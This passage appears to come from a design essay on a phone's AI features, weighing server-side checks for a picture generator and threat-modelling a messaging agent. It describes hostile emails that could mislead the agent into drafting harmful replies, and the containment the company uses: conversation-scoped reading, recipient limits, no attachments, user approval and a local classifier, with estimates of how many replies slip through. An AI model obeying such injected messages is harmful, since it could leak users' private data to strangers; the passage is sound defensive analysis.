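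Enforcing limits on a server means that the company must pay for servers, users can't make new pictures offline, and mistakes are hard to investigate. If the app receives 200,000 harmless picture requests a day and the checks wrongly block 0.5% of them, about 1,000 requests will fail each day. The company will see only the failures that users report.

The main problem for the agent is that a hostile email can mislead its model, even if the model runs on a server, as Apple's does for the most demanding agent tasks. The company therefore lets the agent read only the conversation the user has opened. The agent can write drafts freely, but it can send text only to people already in that conversation, without attachments, and only after the user approves the exact message.

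Suppose hostile messages lead the agent to draft 100 harmful replies. If a local classifier stops 76 of them and users reject four fifths of the rest, about 5 still go out. The real number could be higher, since a message that gets past the classifier may also look harmless to a hurried user. But those replies can contain only text and go only to people in the same conversation. An agent with access to the whole phone could send the user's private files to a stranger.
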